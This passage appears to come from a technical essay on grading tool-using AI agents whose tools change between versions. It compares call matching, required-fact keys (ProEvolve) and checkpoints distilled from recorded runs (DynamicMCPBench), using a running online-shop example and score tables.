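In *ETOM*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2025) built such sets for a benchmark with 2,375 tools from 491 MCP servers. A program found tools with similar descriptions, and a language model judged, pair by pair, whether they did the same job, which produced 145 candidate sets. The researchers then checked which tools could answer actual requests, with people examining the borderline cases, and only 95 sets remained. Descriptions are evidently not enough to show that two tools are interchangeable, so a tester who relies on them alone will probably introduce false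 passes.

Language models can help add acceptable alternatives to an answer key. In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied retrievers, the programs that search a large collection for tools to offer an agent. They had language models split each request into one part for each tool in the original answer key, look for other tools that could do that part, and check that the resulting combinations worked together, since a login token from one service, for example, doesn't work with a tool from another. This raised the average number of acceptable combinations per request from one to 5.3.

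With the longer key, one retriever's advantage from training fell from 7.2 to 3.8 percentage points, so nearly half of that advantage had arisen because the original key was narrow. Agents trained on a benchmark's reference calls could benefit from a narrow key in the same way, by learning which tools the annotators preferred.

Zhu and colleagues' method replaces the reference tools one at a time. That suits a collection where several services offer the same search, but version B replaces a whole chain of calls with a single call to `get_purchase_history`. The answer key for version B therefore needs to include that call as a complete alternative route.

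According to *DetourBench* (2026), a grader called CORE stores whole routes, representing each task as a hand-checked diagram of the acceptable paths through the tools. To score efficiency, it finds the longest acceptable path that is no longer than the agent's and divides that path's length by the length of the agent's. CORE therefore cannot score the efficiency of an agent that finds a shortcut shorter than every path in the diagram. For example, if every path has four calls and the agent needs only one, the score is undefined.

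Arora and colleagues also allow several routes and grade each run against the one it fits best. They warn that this makes scores optimistic, because the grader picks the route after seeing the run. With many routes in the key, even a confused run may resemble one of them. A tester who adds routes should therefore check that known wrong runs still fail.

### Translating the arguments

Renamed parameters need a much smaller repair. In version C, the tester can tell the grader to treat `period` as `month`, and this one entry corrects every task that uses `list_orders`. The same approach works for Stripe's renamed and nested settings. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a version of it to keep their key up to date.

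The grader can also convert values to a common form, so that "March" matches "03", and ignore parameters that don't affect the task. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives the example of `limit`, which sets how many results a tool returns and can vary between equally good runs. But a limit of 1 would leave out one of the customer's March orders, so the grader can't always ignore `limit`.

Changed defaults, such as the one in GitHub's `create_repository` tool, need more care. A grader can handle them by filling in missing values before it compares the calls. If a task requires a public repository, the key would set `private` to false. An agent that supplied only a name under version 1.4 would correctly fail, because the grader would fill in the new default, true. This works only if the tester updates the list of defaults whenever the software changes and includes the intended values in the key, even those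 the original call left out.

Translation can't repair call matching in version D, because the arguments haven't changed. It also fails in version B, where an email address and a month replace a customer number and two order numbers.

### Writing a new key for every version

The most thorough repair is to rewrite the reference calls after each update. Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2024) warned in *SEAL* that fixed answers go out of date quickly as web services change. How much work rewriting them takes depends mainly on how many tasks each update affects.

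Suppose a shop has 300 test tasks, and writing and checking the reference calls takes 45 minutes per task, or 225 hours for the whole answer key. Each month the shop updates its tools, which affects one task in ten. That is about the rate in the package histories that Liu and colleagues collected, if a task uses three tools and the changes are spread evenly. The tester then has to redo 30 tasks a month, which takes 22.5 hours, or 270 hours a year, more than it took to write the original key.

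Someone must also check whether each new tool creates shortcuts. If it takes a minute to decide whether a new tool could help with a task, checking one tool against all 300 tasks takes five hours. One new tool a month adds 60 hours a year, bringing the yearly total to 330 hours.

A language model could draft the new calls and leave a person to check them. If checking takes 10 minutes per task, redoing the affected tasks takes 60 hours a year instead of 270. Many companies can spare that time, so the time required is not by itself a decisive argument against call matching. The estimate also depends on how often the tools change and how much. Many updates only reword a description, and a stable product might need a few days' work a year. A product that changes every week could need more than four times as much work as the shop.

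A new key can still be wrong. If the person checking version D only confirms that the old calls run without errors, the false pass will remain, so they also have to compare the results with what the customer asked for. Even a correct new key contains only the routes that someone thought of, and each new key makes scores harder to compare over time. If the score rises after an update, the agent may have improved, or the annotator may have added a route the agent was already using.

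### Where call matching still works

Call matching suits tests of the call itself. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model turns "my orders from March" into a call to `list_orders` with the right customer and month. A strict comparison is enough if the test supplies the schema and only one tool fits. This is a unit test, which checks only one part of a system, so it doesn't show whether the agent can answer the customer's question.

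The method also suits regression tests, which check that a change to the agent hasn't altered behaviour that was already correct. ADK's developers recommend it for these tests, for workflows that require particular calls in a fixed order, and for tasks where a small difference in a parameter could change the outcome. In each case the tester wants to know about a departure from the reference, even if the final answer is still right.

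A lack of standard answers is a weaker reason to grade tool calls. Because finance questions are open-ended, *FinMCP-Bench* (2026) grades the tools that agents choose to answer them. Its scores measure how closely an agent follows the reference choices, but another set of tools might support equally good advice.

For any of these uses, the tester should save the software version and the full list of tools with the key. Merkle's experience shows why a stored copy of the expected results is not enough. Serrao and colleagues note that BADGER compares saved results, so it cannot detect a query that would now fail because the database's schema has changed. If the saved version differs from the live one, the grader should leave the run unscored until someone has checked the key. Checking only the list of tools can miss a change like the one in version D.

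## Writing down the facts a task requires

In version D of the shop, an agent can make every call in the answer key and still see only the wrong prices. A tester can avoid this problem by using a key that instead lists what the agent has to find out. For the question about March, the key would list that the customer paid $40 for the kettle and $25 for the lamp. Each of these is a required fact, meaning information that a correct solution must obtain, whichever tool supplies it.

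Li and colleagues published ProEvolve in March 2026 and revised it by May. All of them work at Amazon except one, who is at UC Berkeley. ProEvolve derives the facts a task requires while it generates the software and the tasks, so to judge those facts, a tester has to know how it generates both.

### The shop as a graph

ProEvolve represents each version of the software as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). A node is a field in the database, such as the customer number. An edge leads from one field to another that it gives access to, usually by way of a tool. In version A of the shop, the part of the graph that matters for the question about March is a chain:

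email address → customer number → order number → item and price paid

The first step uses `find_user`, the second `list_orders` and the third `get_order_items`. In version B, a single edge for `get_purchase_history` leads from the email address to the items and prices. In version C, the edge for `list_orders` has a new label but joins the same two fields. The agent reaches the same final node in all three versions, so a grader can check which nodes it reached without checking the route.

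A software update is an edit to the graph, and a series of edits turns the original version, G⁽⁰⁾, into G⁽¹⁾, G⁽²⁾ and so on. Each edit starts from the current version and keeps everything it doesn't explicitly remove. It also updates all the schemas, tools and data that depend on each other. For example, if a shop that takes orders adds a tool to cancel them, the new tool can work on the existing order records.

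ProEvolve makes three kinds of edit, always in the same order. The first, which Li and colleagues call completion, adds a capability. Claude Opus 4.5, instructed to act as a product manager, looks for something the shop can't do. In one case it proposed price alerts, which needed four new types of record and seven new tools.

The next stage, saturation, adds shortcuts. A program walks at random through the graph to find chains of several steps, and Claude picks which chains should become single tools. One of these tools, `get_order_refund_summary`, takes an order number and returns the refund amounts. Without it, an agent has to find the number of each return request and then look up the requests one by one.

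The last edit, deprecation, removes access to tools. In one version, the shop's cart service is down for maintenance and its five tools are unavailable, which can make a task impossible. In an airline version, removing the tool that searches for direct flights only makes a task harder, because an agent can still search all one-way flights and pick out the non-stop ones.

### From the graph to a task

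For each version, ProEvolve samples connected parts of the graph and turns each one into a task. In Li and colleagues' worked example, the sample joins a customer, an order, a product and an exchange request through three tools. Claude wrote a story to fit the sample, in which Susan Morales ordered a purple burkini in size M and received a grey one. ProEvolve then updated the database with the records the story needs, including an order that contains the grey item.

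Claude next carries out the task itself, with the sampled part of the graph as a map. This reference walk produces the required facts. After each step, ProEvolve extracts the facts from the tool results and adds them to those it already has:

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ ∪ φ(yₜ)

Here yₜ stands for the tool results at step t, φ for the extraction, and Kₜ for all the facts known after that step.

The walk also determines the order of the customer's messages. Each step makes new parts of the graph reachable, and Claude writes a message asking for something in them. Susan first gives her email address. Once the agent has identified her, it can open her orders, so she asks it to check the one with the burkini. Once the agent has seen the grey item, she asks for an exchange. These three messages are the three states of the task.

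### Grading one state at a time

Each state pairs a request with a criterion:

Iₜ = (uₜ\*, Yₜ\*)

The request, uₜ\*, is what the customer asks for. The criterion, Yₜ\*, is the smallest set of facts needed to satisfy it, which ProEvolve takes from the fields that the reference walk had just reached. A test then runs as follows:

1. A simulated customer, played by Claude Opus 4.5, makes the request for the current state.
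2. The agent calls whatever tools it chooses and replies.
3. The simulated customer extracts the facts from the tool results and the reply, and compares them with the required set.
4. If the set is complete, the customer moves on to the next state. If not, the customer asks a follow-up question and stays in the same state.

The score for a task τ is the share of its T states that the agent satisfies:

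C(τ) = (1/T) × Σ sₜ, summed over t = 1 to T

where sₜ is 1 if the agent satisfied state t and 0 if it didn't. An agent that finds Susan's order but never starts the exchange scores 2/3. The calls that Claude made on the reference walk don't enter the formula.

### The shopping question again

The question about the cheapest item bought in March needs only one state, so the score is either 0 or 1. To pass, the agent must obtain the two prices paid and name the lamp at $25 in its reply. The table compares this score with the share of the four old calls that each run contains.

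| Run | Old calls made | Required facts obtained | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct, opens the lamp order first | 4/4 | 2/2 | Lamp, $25 | Pass |
| B, correct, calls `get_purchase_history` | 0/4 | 2/2 | Lamp, $25 | Pass |
| C, correct, uses `period` | 3/4 | 2/2 | Lamp, $25 | Pass |
| D, correct, also opens the invoices | 4/4 | 2/2 | Lamp, $25 | Pass |
| D, wrong, repeats the old calls | 4/4 | 0/2 | Kettle, $50 | Fail |

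The correct runs all pass and the wrong one fails, with no edits to the key between versions. In version D, the agent in the wrong run sees only the list prices, $50 and $60, so it obtains neither fact.

That result depends on the source of the expected values, which here is the shop's payment records. ProEvolve instead takes its values from tool results during the reference walk. If Claude used `get_order_items` on a walk through version D, and nobody had noticed the change in meaning, the answer key would list $50 and $60. The grader would then pass the agent that made the same mistake and fail the one that opened the invoices.

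A tester can prevent this by taking the expected values from a source that doesn't pass through the tools under test. ProEvolve already has one, because it writes the records for each task into the database before the walk begins. Its three edits don't change what an existing tool returns, so the problem mainly affects testers who apply the method to real software.

### How large and how sound the benchmark is

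The original shop has 51 tools, 1,000 products from an older benchmark called WebShop, and 50 invented customers. From it, Li and colleagues generated 50 sequences of four versions each, for a total of 200. Each sequence includes the original shop, so 150 of the versions are evolved. Across all versions, there are 384 different tools.

The revised paper adds an airline booking system with 20 versions, counted the same way, of which 15 are evolved. Each version of either system has 15 tasks, for a total of 3,000 shop tasks and 300 airline tasks. The shop tasks are split equally into easy, medium and hard.

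ProEvolve checks each new version in four stages. It looks for broken connections in the graph, confirms that the code compiles, runs automatic tests, and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the code carries out the intended edit. If the code doesn't compile or fails a test, Claude Opus 4.5 gets the error message and up to three attempts to repair the code. Li and colleagues still found serious faults in the code of six of the 150 shop versions and two of the 15 airline versions, and excluded those versions.

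The March paper used simpler checks. The code passed 90.83 per cent of its automatic tests, and Li and colleagues reviewed 54 failures from 20 versions by hand. They traced 39 to mistakes in the tests and judged the other 15 minor.

A task can be unfair even when its software works. In an appendix to the revised paper, Li and colleagues report that about 20 to 25 per cent of the failed states they sampled were infeasible with the tools available. The reference walk should have ruled this out, since each state comes from a step that Claude had supposedly completed. *EvoArena* (2026) describes a stricter safeguard for the command-line tasks in its benchmark of changing software. Before a new version of a task enters the benchmark, a reference solution must pass that version's own tests, and the instructions, software and tests must agree with one another. A tester using required facts can do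 something similar by grading the reference walk as if it were an agent's run and dropping any task it fails.

### What the agents scored

Li and colleagues tested five models from 2025, including GPT-5 (August) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November). The table shows how the models scored on one sequence of shop versions when they had no memory of earlier tasks.

| Model | Original shop | New capability | Shortcuts | Access removed |
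|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

All five did worse after the shop removed access to some of its data or tools. GPT-5 and Claude did better with the shortcuts, but the other three did worse.

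Agents lose some points on tasks that no agent could complete. GPT-5 missed 55 per cent of the possible score in the last version. If 20 to 25 per cent of those failures also came from infeasible tasks, no agent could have earned 11 to 14 of those 55 points.

Chance may account for other differences. Li and colleagues give no error bars because they set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero. But the scores still depend on which 15 tasks ProEvolve sampled for each version. If scores on single tasks had a standard deviation of 0.4, a plausible figure for scores between 0 and 1, the average for one version would have a standard error of about 0.10, and the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 0.15. GPT-5's rise from 0.56 to 0.65 could then easily be chance, while its fall from 0.77 to 0.45 would be about twice the standard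 error.

The March paper called this experiment a preliminary study and found no consistent pattern across models. The revision goes further, claiming that linked versions allow "counterfactual capability measurement", which separates an agent's scalability, efficiency and robustness. A counterfactual comparison shows how the same agent would have done on the same work if one thing had been different. These scores can't show that, because ProEvolve samples new tasks for every version. GPT-5's fall to 0.45 therefore reflects both the loss of access and the change of tasks. The edits also accumulate, so the last version has a new capability and shortcuts that the original shop lacked, in addition to what it has lost.

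The length of the tasks also affects the score. An agent can't reach a state until it has satisfied the one before, so after one failure it misses every later state too. An agent that satisfies each state it reaches 90 per cent of the time would score 0.81 on average for tasks with three states and 0.70 for tasks with six, although it is equally reliable on both. The number of calls is also hard to interpret. GPT-5 averaged 12.8 calls per task before the shortcuts and 14.9 after. Shortcuts should save calls, but an agent that gets further into a task also receives more requests.

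Running the same tasks on both versions would give a fairer comparison. Listing each task's required facts makes this easy, because a tester can keep every task whose facts are still available after the update. Liu and colleagues reused their tasks, which let them trace a lower score to its cause, such as the new price filters in the train ticket search.

Adding tools lowered scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but later evidence suggests it does not always do so. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) compares agents given only the tools chosen for a task with agents given the whole accumulated catalogue. Frontier agents passed more often with the full catalogue in both environments tested, but they processed far more text.

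### Memory of earlier versions

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents benefit from remembering earlier tasks. In one condition, the agent could consult its five most recent conversations, including the tool calls and results. In another, it had five short reflections, each written by a language model after a task. The table gives the average score across the four shop versions.

| Model | No memory | Past conversations | Reflections |
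|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Only DeepSeek gained clearly from past conversations. The other four models made fewer calls, but their scores stayed about the same or fell. In the revised paper, Li and colleagues conclude that experience of an earlier version can become stale or misleading.

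The scores partly support that explanation. Memory of past conversations raised DeepSeek's score by 0.15 in the original shop, where nothing had changed yet, and lowered it by 0.09 in the last version. The effect of memory on the scores of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini was also less favorable in the last version than in the original shop. But memory lowered Qwen's score by 0.08 in the original shop, which outdated experience can't explain.

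The design also limits how much harm old experience could do. Agents finished all 15 tasks in a version before moving to the next, and their memory held five tasks, so by the sixth task in a new version, everything in memory came from that version. *EvoHarnessBench* likewise found that accumulated experience did not reliably help when tools changed, and that the benefit varied greatly between environments. It is safer to conclude that memory often failed to help than that outdated memories caused the failures.

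### Facts that only one route needs

A list of required facts can still favour runs that follow the route used to produce it. In version A, a reference walk for the question about March yields five facts: the customer number, two order numbers and two prices. If the key included all five, the correct run in version B would obtain only two and fail, because `get_purchase_history` does not return the other three.

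Li and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping the set of facts for each state as small as possible. But they don't describe a test of whether an agent on another route could do without one of the facts. Such a test matters because, with their shortcuts, one version can contain both a long and a short route to the same data. If Claude takes the long route on its walk, it may pick up an order or request number that an agent on the short route never sees.

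Even the two prices might not always be necessary. Suppose the shop adds a tool called `get_cheapest_purchase`, which takes an email address and a month and returns "lamp, $25". An agent could answer correctly with one call and never see the price of the kettle. It would then fail the test because it had obtained only one of the two required facts. The tester would have to accept either both prices or a result that directly identifies the cheapest purchase.

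Required facts therefore depend on the available tools, though much less than a list of calls does. Renaming or merging tools doesn't change these facts, but adding a tool can if it returns a total, a minimum or some other result that the agent previously had to work out itself.

### A judge without a human check

A grader still has to decide whether the agent obtained the facts. In ProEvolve, that grader is Claude Opus 4.5, which also builds the tasks and plays the customer. Li and colleagues report no human check of its verdicts on states. Their manual review in March covered failures in the software's automatic tests and did not measure how often Claude passes a bad answer or fails a good one.

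Other researchers would find it hard to run the check because the appendix contains the prompts for changing the software and testing the code, but none for extracting facts or judging a state. Li and colleagues say they will release the code once a venue accepts the paper.

The published definition is also unclear about whether a fact must appear in both "tool outputs and response text" or in just one of them. If the response alone is enough, an agent could guess the price of the lamp and pass. If the tool outputs alone are enough, an agent could pass by retrieving both prices, even if it never told the customer which item was cheaper.

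Using Claude to simulate the customer adds another source of error. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested one GPT-5.5 agent with different simulated users, and its average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. The agent's success rate was 52 percentage points lower in runs where the user strayed from the assigned goal. The most common fault, giving away information too early, was associated with a drop of only 4 points. Early disclosure could matter more in ProEvolve, where the simulated customer has the required facts when it writes a follow-up question. If the customer reveals a missing price, the agent can repeat it.

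The errors could well favour the agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models acting as users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models often rated the agents more favourably than the people did. ProEvolve's results show no obvious sign that Claude favours Claude models, since Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average score of the five agents without memory.

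### Writing a required fact

A tester can write the facts for a few hundred tasks by hand, without a graph or a reference walk. The tester starts from the user's question and asks what anyone would need to know to answer it. The table shows some typical first attempts for the shop.

| First attempt | Problem | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order_items` returned 40 | Names a tool, which the shop may replace | The customer paid $40 for the kettle |
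| The lamp costs $25 | Could mean the list price or today's price | The customer paid 25 US dollars for the lamp ordered in March 2026 |
| The customer number is 1182 | Version B doesn't need it | Leave it out |
| The reply contains "$25.00" | Rejects "$25" and "25 dollars" | The reply gives the lamp's price as 25 US dollars, in any format |
| The agent compared the March orders | Too vague to check | One fact for each price, and a reply that names the lamp |

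Units and dates need to be specified carefully. The price paid might include tax or delivery, and if a customer bought two lamps, it might be the price of one or both. An order placed in New York late on 31 March is dated 1 April in London, so the fact should specify the time zone if the shop has customers in both cities. The fact should include these details even when every current tool handles them the same way, because the next version may handle them differently.

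The grader should also accept different ways of writing the same value. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, checks the information in an agent's reply by searching for stored text, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes. If the correct price is $25, a search for "25" would wrongly accept "$125", and a search for "$25.00" would wrongly reject "$25". Converting prices to a number and a currency before comparing them avoids both mistakes. Names need a short list of alternatives, such as "lamp" and "desk lamp".

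Longer replies are easier to check in small pieces. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) splits both the reply and the reference answer into claims that are each either true or false. It drops reference claims that aren't relevant to the question, then looks for a match in the reply for each remaining one. Because it compares claims instead of text, an agent gets the same score whether it answers with a table or a paragraph. It keeps all the claims in the reply, so the grader can also detect when an agent adds something irrelevant.

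The tester can find facts that only one route needs by crossing out each fact in turn and asking whether an agent could still reach a justified answer. An agent in version B can do so without the customer number, but no agent in versions A to D can know that the lamp was cheaper without the price of the kettle. If the task also requires a change, such as Susan's exchange, the tester should add an effect checkpoint, which checks the trajectory for the change itself.

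Some facts will still turn out to be ambiguous or impossible to check. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated company, allows a third verdict, "undecidable", for a vague claim or a run that doesn't contain enough evidence. Graders are told to use it sparingly, because it leaves the whole run without a score until someone corrects the claim or grades it again. For a key that has to outlast several software updates, "undecidable" is a better verdict than failure when a fact is missing, since the shop may no longer provide it.

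## Taking the requirements from a recorded successful run

Writing required facts by hand takes someone who knows what every task involves, and ProEvolve needs a graph of the whole system. A tester who has only a set of live servers can instead let an agent attempt a task, keep a successful run and take the requirements from it. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process. Its software turns each recorded run into effect checkpoints, which are results or changes that any later run must also produce. A company can use it on its own MCP servers.

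### From a goal to a task

A language model first reads the names, descriptions and schemas of the servers' tools and writes goals that a user might have. A goal may mention a particular file or account only if the tester has set one up. Otherwise, the goal must begin with finding out what the server contains.

A second model, the explorer, works toward the goal on the live servers. It gets 12 turns, and the software retries failed attempts. Any server that can change data runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistake does no harm.

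A third model, the distiller, writes the task from the goal, the successful calls and their results. It comes from a different model family than the explorer. It removes the tool names from the request, keeps details such as file names, and lists the checkpoints. A quality check then rejects faulty tasks, such as those whose request doesn't match the checkpoints. In the largest batch, 710 of 959 tasks passed.

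Last, a program grades the recorded run against the new checkpoints and discards the task if the run misses any of them.

### Two kinds of checkpoint

A tool-effect checkpoint requires a successful call to one of a set of interchangeable tools, sometimes with particular arguments. A value checkpoint requires a particular value to appear in a tool result, whichever tool returns it. The distiller may also let the agent's final message supply the value.

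A task can also have forbidden effects, which Kamiński and colleagues call minefields. If a customer only asks about a purchase, cancelling it could be a minefield, and an agent that cancels it fails no matter how many checkpoints it has met. A task can also have a partial order, which fixes the sequence of two effects only when one depends on the other, as when an agent has to find a purchase before refunding it. Few of the published tasks contain either kind of constraint.

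A value checkpoint is almost the same as a required fact. A tool-effect checkpoint is closer to call matching, except that it names a set of tools instead of one. The difference between the two kinds of checkpoint matters once the software changes. Suppose the explorer answered the question about the March purchases in version A of the shop. The distiller could write tool effects for `find_user`, `list_orders` (with `month` set to March) and `get_order_items`, or value checkpoints for the two prices paid, $40 and $25. The table shows which later runs would pass on the live shop.

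| Run | Tool effects | Values |
|---|---|---|
| B, correct, calls `get_purchase_history` | Fail | Pass |
| C, correct, uses `period` | Fail | Pass |
| D, correct, also opens the invoices | Pass | Pass |
| D, wrong, repeats the old calls | Pass | Fail |
| A, wrong, sees both prices but names the kettle | Pass | Pass |

A tester who expects updates should therefore tell the distiller to prefer values and use tool effects only for actions such as a refund. The published tasks rely heavily on tool effects, with about 2.5 per task.

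### Comparing three companies

Kamiński and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a comparison of the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The request includes the latest ticker information, the most recent quarterly earnings and one year of price history. The explorer made 11 calls, and the distiller reduced the run to six checkpoints.

| In the recorded run | Checkpoint |
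|---|---|
| `get_tickers_info`, one call for all three companies | The same tool, with all three stock symbols |
| `get_earnings`, one call per company | The same tool, with the period set to quarterly |
| `download`, one year of prices | `download` or `get_price_history`, with the period set to one year |
| `get_financials`, one balance sheet per company | The same tool, for a yearly balance sheet |
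| `get_financials`, one income statement per company | The same tool, for a yearly income statement |
| The final message | Contains "Apple", "Microsoft", "Google", "fundamentals", "earnings" and "balance sheet" |

The task has no forbidden effects, and an agent can produce the required effects in any order. It can also get the price history from either of two tools.

Two of the checkpoints, the yearly balance sheets and income statements, seem to come from the explorer's route, since the user never asked for them. Yearly statements are a sensible way to judge financial health, but an agent that used the quarterly ones, which may be more recent, would fail.

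Other checkpoints are too loose. The earnings checkpoint specifies only the period, so a single call for Apple would satisfy it, although the explorer looked up all three companies. The price history checkpoint has the same gap. The last checkpoint checks words but not figures, so an agent could swap Apple's earnings with Microsoft's and still pass. It would also fail a correct reply that discussed assets and debts without using the words "balance sheet".

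Re-scoring the explorer's recorded run can't reveal any of these faults, because that run meets all six checkpoints. Someone has to read the task and ask what else should pass or fail.

### What the models scored

Kamiński and colleagues used 121 servers to generate 1,845 tasks and tested 24 models on 750 of them, 50 from each of 15 categories. For example, one category has tempting look-alike tools, and another puts destructive tools next to safe ones. Each agent had the tools it needed plus eight others.

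When an agent made a call during the test, the software looked for a similar call in the recorded run and returned the recorded result. This method, called replay, avoids the live servers and gives every model the same data no matter when the test takes place.

A task counted as solved only if the model passed it in all three attempts. The weakest model, SmolLM3-3B, solved 7 per cent of the tasks, and the best, Qwen3.7-max, solved 51 per cent. Thirty-one per cent of the tasks were not solved by any model. The average success rate fell from 39 per cent on chains of one or two tools to 13 per cent on chains of five or more. The models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini but no larger model from Anthropic or OpenAI, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest agents.

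Qwen3.7-max passed 58.9 per cent of its single attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed about 20 per cent of them three times in a row. It did so on 51 per cent, so it mostly passed or failed the same tasks every time. Hard tasks would produce that pattern, but so would a grader that rejects a valid method whenever the agent uses it.

Some of the tasks were certainly faulty. Kamiński and colleagues had written part of the collection before they enforced the re-scoring step. When they applied it afterwards, 104 of the 750 tasks failed, meaning that the run that supposedly solved the task did not meet its checkpoints. These tasks were 4.3 times as likely as the rest to go unsolved by every model, which implies that they made up about two-fifths of the unsolved tasks, though only 14 per cent of the total. Without them, every model's score rises by about six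 points and the ranking stays the same.

A model may also do better on tasks written by models from its own family. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9 per cent of its own family's tasks and 46.4 per cent of the others. Across all the families that wrote tasks, the average advantage was only half a point, because other models did worse on their own family's tasks. Using tasks from many families keeps such effects small in the overall ranking, but a company that has a single model write its whole test lacks that protection.

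### How often the grader is wrong

Annotators reviewed all 750 results from Qwen3.6-35B, the strongest model that the researchers ran on their own hardware. They gave 975 verdicts in total.

| | Annotator passes the run | Annotator fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes the run | 488 | 26 |
| Grader fails the run | 230 | 231 |

The grader and the annotators agreed 74 per cent of the time. The annotators confirmed 95 per cent of the grader's passing grades but disagreed with half of its failing grades. The model's success rate was 74 per cent according to the annotators and 53 per cent according to the grader.

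The grader passed 26 of the 257 runs that the annotators failed, or one in ten, although Kamiński and colleagues conclude that it almost never passes a wrong run. The 95 per cent figure is high partly because most of this model's runs were good. If only a fifth of a weaker agent's runs were good, and the grader made each kind of mistake at the same rate as here, 37 per cent of that agent's passes would be false.

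The paper's abstract calls the scoring reliable and cites a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. That number measures how well the annotators agreed with one another about whether the grader was right. Agreement between the grader and the annotators, calculated from the table using the same coefficient, is about 0.51.

Kamiński and colleagues accept that the grader is strict and treat the scores as lower bounds. Because they checked only one model, they don't know whether the strictness lowers every model's score equally. An agent that often takes unusual routes could lose more points than the others and drop in the ranking.

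The annotators also found that the explorer's own answer was fully correct for only 79 per cent of tasks, although they agreed less with one another about this. Kamiński and colleagues treat the finding as a reason to grade effects, since comparing replies with those answers would penalise good agents on about one task in five. The finding also weakens the case for taking requirements from the recorded run. If the explorer's answer was partly wrong, the explorer may have missed something or looked in the wrong place, and the checkpoints from its run could contain the same mistake.

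### Other routes to the same result

Kamiński and colleagues describe the checkpoints as path-agnostic, meaning that an agent can pass by any valid route. However, 3,930 of the 4,651 tool-effect checkpoints in the collection (84.5 per cent) accept only one tool. The rest accept between two and 12.

A checkpoint with one tool may be fair if no other tool does the job, but that is rare across the MCP ecosystem. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) grouped 1.3 million tools by what they do and found at least one comparable alternative for 98.5 per cent of them. They found 18 tools just for sending an email through Gmail. But an agent in DynamicMCPBench chooses from a short list, which would leave out most of these alternatives. The sets are more likely to be unfair when a tester gives the agent many more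 tools, or when an update adds some.

The researchers audited 100 tasks themselves, by hand and without blinding. They judged that all 67 listed alternatives worked as well as the original tool, and that 261 of 264 tool-effect checkpoints came from a successful call and were necessary to the goal. They did not look for alternatives that the distiller had left out.

Annotators would pass half of the failed runs, which is puzzling if nearly every checkpoint is necessary. Missing alternatives or overly specific arguments, like the yearly balance sheets, could explain this. Value checkpoints may also contribute, since they made up 49 per cent of the checkpoints that agents missed and the audit of individual checkpoints covered only tool effects.

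Replay restricts the routes further. If an agent's call is less than 75 per cent similar to every recorded call, the software returns an error. An agent that takes a route the explorer never tried therefore fails, even if that route would work on the live server. In the paper's own example of a free choice, the checkpoint lists `download` and `get_price_history` as equally good ways to get the price history. The explorer used `download`, so an agent that called `get_price_history` would get an error under replay because there is no recorded result for it. Only the software's live mode allows the choice, and the published scores don't use that mode.

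Kamiński and colleagues also built an optional LLM judge that can overturn a failed tool-effect checkpoint when the agent achieved the same effect with another tool. They left it off for the published scores but tried it on 4,500 failed checkpoints, and four judging models overturned between 4.9 and 5.7 per cent of them. The judge considers only successful calls, and under replay an unrecorded alternative usually returns an error, so these rates don't establish how many alternatives are missing.

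Another experiment has the same problem. On 150 tasks, agents had to work with whatever tools a search program picked from a catalogue of 1,168. With eight tools per task, the program found an accepted tool for every checkpoint in only 48 per cent of tasks. Across all search settings, agents made 1,905 attempts at tasks where an accepted tool was missing, and passed once. Kamiński and colleagues attribute these failures to the search program. But an agent that found a good substitute among its tools would also have failed, because the grader would not have accepted it.

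Recording a second successful run would expose many of these problems. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on configuring software for deployment, 132 of the 136 tasks had a second solution that passed the tests. A tester can get a second run by hiding the tools the explorer used the first time and letting it try again. If the new run reaches the goal but fails the checkpoints, the checkpoints are too narrow. The tester can also add the new run's results to the recording, so that replay supports both routes.

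Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, take this further and derive the requirements from two to ten successful runs. Their program merges the runs into one graph and keeps the states that every successful path passes through. For example, when an agent opens a code editor, a loading screen appears in only some runs, so the program treats it as optional. In the shop example, a run with the old tools and a run with `get_purchase_history` would have only the customer's email address and the two prices in common, so the program would automatically drop the customer and order numbers.

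The evidence for the method is limited. Sharma and colleagues gave their program three successful runs, and it correctly classified 25 others, all from one artificial test in the VS Code editor. The program matched states using screenshots, so a tester would need another way to match tool results. If all the recorded runs follow the same steps, every step will look essential.

Searching for alternative tools can fill some of the remaining gaps. To check their sets of interchangeable tools, Dong and colleagues used a program to fetch the ten most relevant tools for each request, then had a language model pick all those that could fulfil it. The same search could show how many valid tools DynamicMCPBench's distiller had missed.

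### What the user is told

Kamiński and colleagues don't grade the final answer, because a stored answer goes out of date when the data change. Some value checkpoints do search the final message for words, as in the comparison of the three companies, but they don't test whether the message is true.

This is a serious gap because 88 per cent of the tasks only read data, so the reply is all that the user gets from them. In the last row of the shop table, the agent saw that the lamp cost $25 and the kettle $40, then told the customer that the kettle was cheaper, yet it still met every checkpoint.

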